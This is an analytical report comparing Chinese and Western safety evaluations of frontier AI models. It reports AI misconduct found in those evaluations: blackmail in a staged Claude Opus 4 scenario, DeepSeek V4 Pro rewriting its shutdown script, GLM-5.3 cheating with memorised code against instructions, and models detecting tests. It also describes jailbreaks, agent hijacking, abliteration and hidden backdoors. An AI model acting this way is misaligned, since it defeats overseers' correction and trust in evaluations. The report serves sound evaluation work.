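Alibaba has disclosed the least of these developers relative to its size. Its 2025 Qwen3 technical report covered mathematics, coding, reasoning and languages in detail but included no tests for cyber, CBRN or loss-of-control risks. Alibaba had signed the CAICT commitments five months earlier.

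In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models that code well usually have some skill at finding flaws in code, so a cyber test is the obvious one to ask for.

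Keeping the weights closed reduces the risk of misuse because Alibaba can block an abusive user or repair a safeguard. But outsiders can test the model only through Alibaba's service, with whatever filters it applies, so the company's own disclosures matter more than they do for an open model.

### A Chinese safety report beside a Western system card

A system card is a long document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its safety tests and release decision. DeepSeek's closest equivalent is the safety report that accompanied its R1 paper in Nature in September 2025. The table compares it with Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Both documents are old, and DeepSeek's new policy should change several entries for its future models.

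| Item | DeepSeek-R1 safety report | Claude Opus 4 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Six public benchmarks and 1,120 questions of its own | Anthropic's own request sets |
| Languages | About 50 | Fewer |
| CBRN | Some requests, scored for harmful answers | Trial in which people planned a bioweapon with and without the model; plans scored about 2.5 times higher with it |
| Cyber | Some requests, scored for harmful answers | Hacking challenges, scored by the number solved |
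| Loss of control | No tests | Tests for sabotage, deception and self-preservation; blackmail in 84% of runs of one staged scenario |
| Outside testers | None | Apollo Research, UK AISI and the US center |
| Timing | Eight months after the weights | Same day as the model |
| Effect on release | None possible | Stricter safeguards, because Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its CBRN threshold |

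The main gap is in the CBRN and cyber entries. DeepSeek measured what R1 would say, while Anthropic measured what Claude could help someone do, so their numbers cannot be put on one scale. DeepSeek's report was better in two respects. It covers far more languages, and anyone can rerun its public benchmarks on the published weights, whereas readers of Anthropic's card have to trust the company's account of its bioweapon trial.

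The timing of the tests matters even more, because a bad result cannot stop a release once the weights are out. DeepSeek's new policy would correct this by putting the tests and the committee's decision before the release.

Using Anthropic's card as the example also makes Western disclosure look better than it often is. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a model card, and a group of British lawmakers accused it of breaking its Seoul commitment. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and xAI released Grok 4 without one and published it later. All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments. In all these documents, the developer chooses the tests, so a missing result may mean that the developer found nothing or that it didn't test.

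### Why Chinese disclosure is thin

Regulation best explains the pattern. Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority, and the authorities still care most about content, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. This would explain why the companies publish refusal rates and descriptions of their training data. Chow noted that DeepSeek explained its training as Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry. If this is right, disclosure could change quickly once the regulator asked for something else. Concordia AI's Brief #30 also reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department, which is a sign of wider interest in safety.

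Cost is a weaker explanation. Several people told the Asia Society that US restrictions on chips leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing. They have an interest in seeing the restrictions lifted, but the argument is somewhat persuasive for a company like Z.ai, whose finances an analyst quoted by eWeek called "completely unsustainable". A trial with human volunteers is expensive, but a hacking benchmark costs very little compared with training a model of two or three trillion parameters. Alibaba can certainly afford both kinds of test.

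Open weights let outsiders inspect a model's behavior, as DeepSeek argues, but only after release. Some developers may feel that this makes their own tests less necessary, but it is not a good reason to skip them. It also no longer applies to Qwen4-Max, whose weights are not open.

**Secrecy** is the hardest explanation to check, because outsiders cannot distinguish a company that tests and keeps quiet from one that does not test. A company might keep quiet because publishing a finding that its model can help with weapons could bring restrictions from Beijing or Washington (Zhipu is already under US export restrictions) or help attackers choose which model to download. Western developers also withhold details of their biology tests to avoid helping attackers. A developer could address these concerns by publishing the type of test, the score and the resulting decision while keeping the tasks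 private. This would give a foreign evaluator enough information to know which questions to ask.

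## Reading the results of Chinese evaluation bodies

Even when Chinese developers disclose little about their models, outside evaluators in China may have tested them. These evaluators' published results range from content checks, which cover the most services but reveal almost nothing about dangerous capability, to hacking and biology tests that a Western tester would recognize.

### The content test for public services

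A company that registers a chatbot for the Chinese public has to assess it and submit a report. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out how to do this, and a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the same registration process, so in practice companies have to meet it.

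The text of the standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sorts 31 risks into five groups:

- violations of core socialist values, from inciting subversion to pornography (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as copyright infringement (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation (7)
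- badly wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information (2)

A company or outside assessor then runs three tests on the model:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
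| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. This is an advantage over measuring only how often a model refuses. The content test uses the model's output before any filter has changed it.

Even so, a pass provides little information about a model's dangerous capabilities. None of the 31 risks is about building weapons, breaking into networks or escaping human control. An assessor could count a nerve agent recipe as a danger to national security, but question banks don't have to include a request for one.

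The pass mark for content applies to the total score, so a model can pass despite failing every question on one risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes the required minimum of 50 on terrorism and extremism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. The model could fail all 25, answer everything else acceptably and pass with 97.5%. The standard doesn't supply the questions, so two companies with the same score may have taken tests of very different difficulty.

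In the general provisions of its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. The document included no tests for any of these risks, and the passage is missing from the requirements and risk list of the 2025 standard.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

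CAICT has come closer to measuring dangerous capability, at least for cyberattacks. In July 2025 it released tests of 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, reported that CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

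The full results followed in November. AI Safety in China reported that non-experts using the models obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks, which disguise a harmful request, and resisted only 53.7% of malicious tasks that involved rewriting existing code.

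The 32.7% is the most useful of these figures because it measures what a user gets. But it mixes ability with willingness, because the rate falls both when a model refuses and when it writes code that doesn't work. A reader would need separate rates for these two kinds of failure before comparing the figure with a Western hacking score. It would also help to know how often similar people succeed without a model.

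According to ChinAI, companies register for a round of testing with CAICT, which then issues certificates and publishes results, most of them anonymized. A developer that expects a bad result can therefore stay away, and a foreign reader may learn that a high-risk model exists but not which one. This is not much help to someone deciding whether to allow a particular model on a company network.

AI Safety in China noted that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark it had expanded that February. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many didn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, so a good content score doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well when it can act.

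In its November 2025 report, CAICT acknowledged that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests look more at compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. The think tank also gave loss of control a medium-to-low ranking that year, scoring it high on severity but low on likelihood and technological maturity. If CAICT still ranks risks this way, it may be slow to introduce loss-of-control tests.

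### How Shanghai AI Laboratory derives a risk

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI designed their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for severe risks from the start. It breaks each risk into three parts:

- **Deployment environment:** where people use the model, and under what controls.
- **Threat source:** who or what would cause the harm. According to the laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, this is an outside attacker for misuse and the model's own tendency to undermine control for loss of control. For accidents it is an error by the operator or the model, and for "systemic" risks a poor fit between AI and social institutions.
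- **Enabling capability:** what the model must be able to do for the threat to succeed.

In a biological attack, for example, the environment might be a model that anyone can download, the threat source might be a small group with little laboratory experience, and the capability might be working out why an experiment failed. Together, these describe a route to harm that a tester can examine. The same capability is less worrying if the developer offers the model only to laboratories it has vetted.

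The framework sets two kinds of line. A red line is an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, such as a mass-casualty attack. A yellow line is an early warning, defined as a concrete threat scenario that could lead to such an outcome. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses these lines to divide models into three zones. Developers can deploy a green model routinely and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers should suspend development or deployment of a red model until they have reduced the risk.

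The zone is much closer to a Western threshold than TC260's grades are, because it depends on whether a model could make a particular attack possible. But it also depends on the deployment environment, so a Western reader should look for the underlying capability result.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapted the scheme for open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion document by Concordia AI and Z.ai. They kept the red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the framework and used a fourth dimension, societal resilience. They also concluded that tests before release should trigger action at a lower level of capability than for a closed model, since nobody can monitor or withdraw the weights afterwards. This correction is sensible and more cautious than DeepSeek's rule of comparing a new model with those already available.

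Tse and colleagues' decision to leave loss of control out of the risks that open release makes worse is less convincing. They found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk, and promised to add it if evidence appeared. But if an open model resists correction, the company that released it can't switch off thousands of copies on other people's computers, as it could with a closed model.

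### The technical reports of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 report applied the framework to 18 models available by July 10 of that year, eight of them Chinese. The 18 models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none crossed a red line.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates the tests for 13 newer models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It reports its main results without zones, so readers can't look up which models have moved from green to yellow.

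| Domain | What the laboratory tested | Zone in 2025 | Update in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Hacking challenges and full attacks | Green for all | Models solved easy and medium challenges but failed at long or complex ones |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, finding errors in laboratory protocols | Yellow not ruled out for most | None |
| Persuasion | Changing opinions through dialogue | Yellow for most | Reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier models |
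| Deception | Lying under pressure, underperforming on purpose | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Flaws in 1–5% of training data could make a model dishonest in other areas |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share developers' goals while pursuing others | Green for all | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | New test under threat of termination |
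| Collusion | Fraud by several agents together | None | None |

The heading "uncontrolled AI research" is misleading for Western readers, who would expect a test of whether a model can do a researcher's work. Shanghai AI Lab instead tested whether a model hides its real goals during development, which is a propensity. A green result therefore doesn't mean the model is bad at AI research.

The biology result deserves more attention than the green zones. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line, and wrote that it needed more detailed threat modeling and deeper tests to go further. Anthropic had responded to similar doubts about Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The laboratory could not do the same for other companies' models, and its 2026 update left out biology and chemistry. A foreign government would probably want this gap in the Chinese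 results filled more than any other.

For cyber offense, the methods are easier to compare. The laboratory used CyBench, an American set of "capture the flag" challenges in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. It also built its own test, PACEbench, which is meant to be more realistic and includes several machines, uncertain targets and working defenses. In the first version, none of the seven models tested got past a defense such as a web application firewall, according to AI Safety in China. The 2026 version had 32 environments.

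Liu and colleagues noticed that models tended to solve a challenge on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. This may reflect a limit of the models or weak elicitation, meaning that the test didn't bring out their full ability. More attempts, better tools or a better prompt can turn a failure into a success. Before treating a failure as evidence that a model is safe, a Western tester should ask how many attempts the model had and what software controlled it.

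The general ability tests in the 2025 report show how much settings can affect scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 on a mathematics competition with its reasoning mode on and 30 with it off. The laboratory listed the newer Claude Sonnet 4 only with reasoning off, which probably understates what it could do. These scores did not directly affect the risk zones, but a dangerous capability test can understate a model's abilities in the same way.

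The results also go out of date quickly. Only six months after the 2026 report, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, so the report's cyber findings for GLM-4.7 are not a reliable guide to Z.ai's current models. The laboratory chose only models that were already available, so its findings came too late to affect their release. The 2026 list included no DeepSeek model.

The laboratory is state-backed, so it may find it hard to publish results that embarrass the government or a leading Chinese company. Its director, Zhou Bowen, co-wrote the 2026 report and has chaired TC260's AI safety working group since March 2026. That role could help the laboratory's tests become part of Chinese standards, but it is also a reason for outsiders to repeat the tests where they can.

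Evaluation bodies compete within China as well. In February 2026, the same month as CAICT's new benchmark and the laboratory's second report, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented a third set of frontier tests, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. None of the three provides "the Chinese result", so a foreign reader should name the tester along with the score.

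### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeats its tests to show trends, which a single report cannot do. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers across four domains: cyber offense, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

The platform reports three figures, as *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains:

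- The Capability Score reflects dangerous knowledge and skills. The tests include CyBench and BioLP-Bench, in which a model looks for errors in biology protocols.
- The Safety Score reflects behavior, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists 31 kinds of jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards) and how honest it is.
- The Risk Index combines the two. It goes up with capability and down with safety.

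A capable model with strong safeguards can therefore get the same index as a weaker model with hardly any. This is reasonable for closed models, but the Capability Score alone is the better guide for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

The first report found that, over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model rose 31% in cyber offense, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This measure is a running maximum, so it cannot fall even if later models improve. The trends for each developer are more informative. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every domain. The indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in the three misuse domains, while Tencent's Hunyuan's index rose steeply in biology. Concordia AI is based in Beijing, so its decision to publish results so flattering to American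 companies counts in its favor.

Most of the benchmarks are American and in English, which makes the scores easy to compare with Western ones. However, developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, and an English test can miss a weakness that appears only in Chinese. Some tests also leave little room to separate the best models. In one year, the top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software flaws and from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of cyberattack knowledge. CyBench still had room, with its top score rising from 25 to 40.

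To assess loss of control, the monitor relied partly on MASK, a test of honesty. Dishonesty is a plausible warning sign because a dishonest model may misreport its capabilities or intentions. But an honest model could still take a dangerous action and admit it afterwards.

Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. One would expect this if developers put most of their effort into teaching models to refuse harmful requests, which does little to stop a model from deceiving its user.

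Version 2.0 of the platform followed on July 19 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On August 12, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Two days later, Z.ai announced that it was delaying GLM-5.3, which makes the direction of the change easy to believe.

The size of the increase is harder to interpret. The first report put the rise over a whole year at 50% or less, and the much larger jump came with a new version of the platform. New tests or a new formula can raise an index, just as new models can. To separate these causes, a reader would need old models' scores under version 2.0 or new models' scores on the 2025 benchmarks.

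### DeepSeek's commissioned assessment

In November 2026, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but the fee did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no say in the design or the findings.

They found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five domains tested: cyber offense, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under the policy DeepSeek published a week later, this would put the model in L1, the tier whose models need only standard checks before release. But the model could help a user find and exploit security flaws, although it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines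 on some biology tests.

The model's safeguards were weaker than its capability results might suggest. Jailbreaks that adapted to its answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails, which do not come with the weights, restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

In the shutdown tests, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. If those rates hold up, they provide some of the evidence that Tse and colleagues found lacking, because an open release lets people run the model without guardrails. But Concordia AI warned that the model often recognized this benchmark as a test. It may have behaved better than in real use, or played along with an obviously artificial story. The evaluators also saw some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit holes in the test environment,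 which can inflate a capability score.

The report is unusually candid about such problems, and Western readers can use more of it than of any other result described here. Concordia AI is still not fully independent, because it depends on developers for this kind of work and wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models compared. Western evaluators that work by invitation have similar conflicts of interest.

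The larger gap is technical, because Concordia AI tested the model only through an API and so could not retrain it as an attacker with the weights could. The report also came out more than three months after the August date in the model's name, too late to inform a decision about releasing that version.

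## Testing Chinese open-weight models from outside China

A laboratory that downloads the weights of a Chinese model can run it on its own computers, retrain it as an attacker would and repeat a test as often as it likes, without asking the developer. Concordia AI had fewer options when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through an API. American, British and Japanese government testers have published results on Chinese models, mostly on hacking.

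### Downloaded weights or the company's service

Testing through the developer's own service is simpler, and it shows what customers get, including the company's filters. It is also the only option for a closed model such as Qwen4-Max. But the company can see the test questions and can change the model or its filters during a test.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It ran a compressed version, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. Compression or wrong settings can make a model seem weaker than it is, so CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests.

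### Getting the model's best performance

A hacking test requires agent software that lets the model run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. CAISI uses a simple agent that comes with Inspect, the British testing software, and sets the same limit for each model. In GLM-5.2's exploit test, the limit was 300 messages per task.

A difference of a few points between two testers' reports means little, because small choices in testing affect the scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without an answer format that Z.ai recommends. On ExploitBench, it scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in a British-American study published the same month.

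UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* allowed five attempts at each short task. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a compiled program functions, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. They didn't tune their setup for the open models, so they think they slightly underestimated what those models can do.

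Tests that set the same token limit for every model (tokens are the word fragments that models process) also don't account for differences in price. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attack run would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

CAISI measures American models' abilities with the developers' outer filters switched off, so that blocked requests don't count as inability. It leaves refusal training in place in both American and Chinese models.

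### Testing safeguards and choosing comparison models

CAISI's cyber safeguard test for GLM-5.2 used 30 openly malicious requests. The testers sent them first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. They scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, since a jailbroken model may give a long but useless answer.

Agent hijacking needs a separate test because the victim is the user. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email that tells it to forward the user's passwords. CAISI gives the agent simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and counts how often it carries out the attacker's task.

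A score means little without comparison models, and CAISI uses a method from school testing to combine results from many benchmarks. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. That gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI converts such gaps into months by finding an earlier American model with a similar score.

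Using this single number is convenient, but it requires assuming that all the tasks measure one underlying ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can get the same overall score as one with the opposite strengths. Separate scores for each domain are more useful for assessing dangerous capabilities.

### CAISI's evaluations from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as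 many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI's narrower evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, published that December, covered abilities and political content but gave no hijacking or jailbreak results. The model scored 40% on the hacking challenges of CyBench, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Its answers agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded the question set, so these percentages aren't comparable with September's.

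In May 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro only on capability and cost. It placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. But V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

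In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI brought back the hijacking and jailbreak tests and left out political narratives. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code engine and builds the most powerful attack it can. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on this test, well over twice GLM-5.2's score.

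GLM-5.2 did much better on security than the DeepSeek models had. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded, although it succumbed sooner than American closed models to software-generated attacks tailored to it. It refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI presented as ordinary technical work, which a refusal rate based only on the malicious requests would not have shown.

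UK AISI also estimated a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on its short cyber tasks. On simulated networks, where the model has to sustain a long attack, GLM-5.2 performed like a model almost seven months older. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. Its internal tests in 2025 found open models six to ten months behind.

### The British-American test of Kimi K3

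Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American testers evaluated the model before the weights were available and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. They ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The testers did not name the American models. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

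The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, the American models step 28.5 and GLM-5.2 step 11. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. For an attacker who can keep trying, that one success matters more than the average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

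### How fast can an assessment be?

In its 2026 report *Red Lines*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release. The assessments would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. The magazine 文化纵横 published a Chinese translation of the report.

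Early warnings would be useful, but CAISI (2026) finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later. Even the narrow K3 study took a week, and its overall cyber estimate had a wide margin of error because it used only one benchmark. In three days, a government could probably run automated jailbreak and hijacking tests and one or two hacking benchmarks, but not a careful biology study. It would be more realistic to publish a short notice first and a fuller report a few weeks later.

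### Tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). eWeek reported that Z.ai built both models on the same 700-billion-parameter base and credited the gains to further training. Within a month of its publication, the assessment of GLM-5.2 was therefore a poor guide to Z.ai's best model.

Foreign testers have since supported the claim of a large jump. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

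Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 and found that the model could build complete exploits by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic benefits from this comparison because it competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, but anyone with the weights can check the results for GLM-5.3.

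Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran the usual hacking tests on GLM-5.3 and also tested its propensity to disobey instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model repeatedly output code from memory even after Irregular forbade it to.

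This is a problem for capability scores as well as obedience. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw even if it isn't very good at finding flaws, and cutting off its internet access doesn't prevent this. Irregular has found the same behavior in closed models, so Chinese and Western testers both need code that no model has seen.

Foreign testing remains weakest in biology. CNAS noted that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, against a human average of 22.6%. But the strictest studies of how much models help with bioweapons have left out Chinese models. One from February 2026 covered only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and it answered more of them than American models did. However, CAISI scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether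 the answers would have helped anyone.

### Objections to the Western tests

Readers of the K3 study can't repeat its comparison with American models because they can't tell which models produced the 76.2% average, how many there were or whether the public could use them. The testers may have had to protect developers who gave them early access, but they could still have published the number of models and the range of scores. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is easier to check because anyone can obtain both models. The testers disclosed that four publicly released closed models had completed the network attack, so the American lead doesn't depend entirely on secret models.

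CAISI's private test sets raise a similar problem. A Chinese developer can't inspect PortBench, CAISI's software engineering test, for mistakes or for tasks that happen to suit American models. The argument for keeping it private is that developers can train on public questions, and Irregular's findings show how much memory can contribute to a score. CAISI says it chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, but outsiders can't verify this. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so private questions can't explain the whole gap. The two sides could have a third party hold the private tasks and run them on everyone's models.

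The objection to political measures is strongest for the 2025 evaluations. CAISI listed the model's repetition of Party narratives alongside hijacking and jailbreaks as reasons to distrust DeepSeek. Measuring whether a model repeats propaganda is legitimate, but the result is unrelated to how easily someone can hijack an agent. Presenting the two together is the American counterpart of including forbidden political content in Chinese safety scores. CAISI left the propaganda measure out of its reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3, which makes those reports much easier for a Chinese evaluator to use.

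It is also reasonable to distrust a government's tests of its rivals' products. US officials can have a reason to make Chinese models look weak, to help American sales, or dangerous, to support the case for restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also reported findings that favor Chinese models, including V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and UK AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 agreed with CAISI's. Shen pointed out that the K3 results undercut the growing anxiety in Washington about Chinese models.

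Politicians can drop the qualifications from testers' findings when they use them. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. They concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. One of their main pieces of evidence was Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which they attributed only to an American frontier developer. The conclusion is plausible for cybersecurity, given UK AISI's earlier estimate, but readers should know that a competitor supplied part of the evidence.

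The committees also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. For example, a benchmark of a few hundred tasks would almost certainly not find a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase. Passing the tests above therefore doesn't prove that a model is free of hidden behavior.

### What a safeguard test means when users can remove the safeguards

A safeguard test on a closed model estimates how often an attacker would succeed, but on an open-weight model it shows only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompting, because attackers can also change the weights. They can retrain the model or use abliteration, which edits the weights to remove refusals. The House committees estimated the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing.

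Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also built systems for GLM-5.3 that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave these out. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it compared the weights alone with American models that had their developers' filters on. The comparison fairly represents what a malicious user can get from each model, but not Z.ai's hosted service, which CAISI did not test.

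To estimate what a malicious user could do with an open model, a tester needs a capability score from a version without refusals. CAISI did not produce such a score for GLM-5.2. Results from hijacking tests stay useful after the weights are public, because an agent's user has no reason to remove its protection against hijackers.

### Models that recognize a test

In 2026, Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu for evaluation awareness. It used an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or continued operation. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the situation was probably fictional.

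The Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from near zero to close to American levels in a few months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and Claude 4.5 Opus nearly 80%. Neo Research linked the rise to the models' greater general ability, so newer Chinese models probably recognize tests at least as often.

Constantin also reported that the models change their behavior when they notice a test. Evidence that a model noticed a test doesn't prove that its behavior changed as a result. A tester would have to compare runs in which the model noticed the test with similar runs in which it didn't, and even then the model might have noticed in some of the second group without writing it down.

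Propensity tests are the most distorted when a model recognizes that it is being tested, and refusal rates may also look too high. Capability scores are probably more reliable because the model would have to fail on purpose to distort them, although TC260 has cited reports of models doing so. With open weights, a tester can read the model's full reasoning and examine its internals for signs that it recognizes the test. Testers of a closed model usually need the developer's help to do this.

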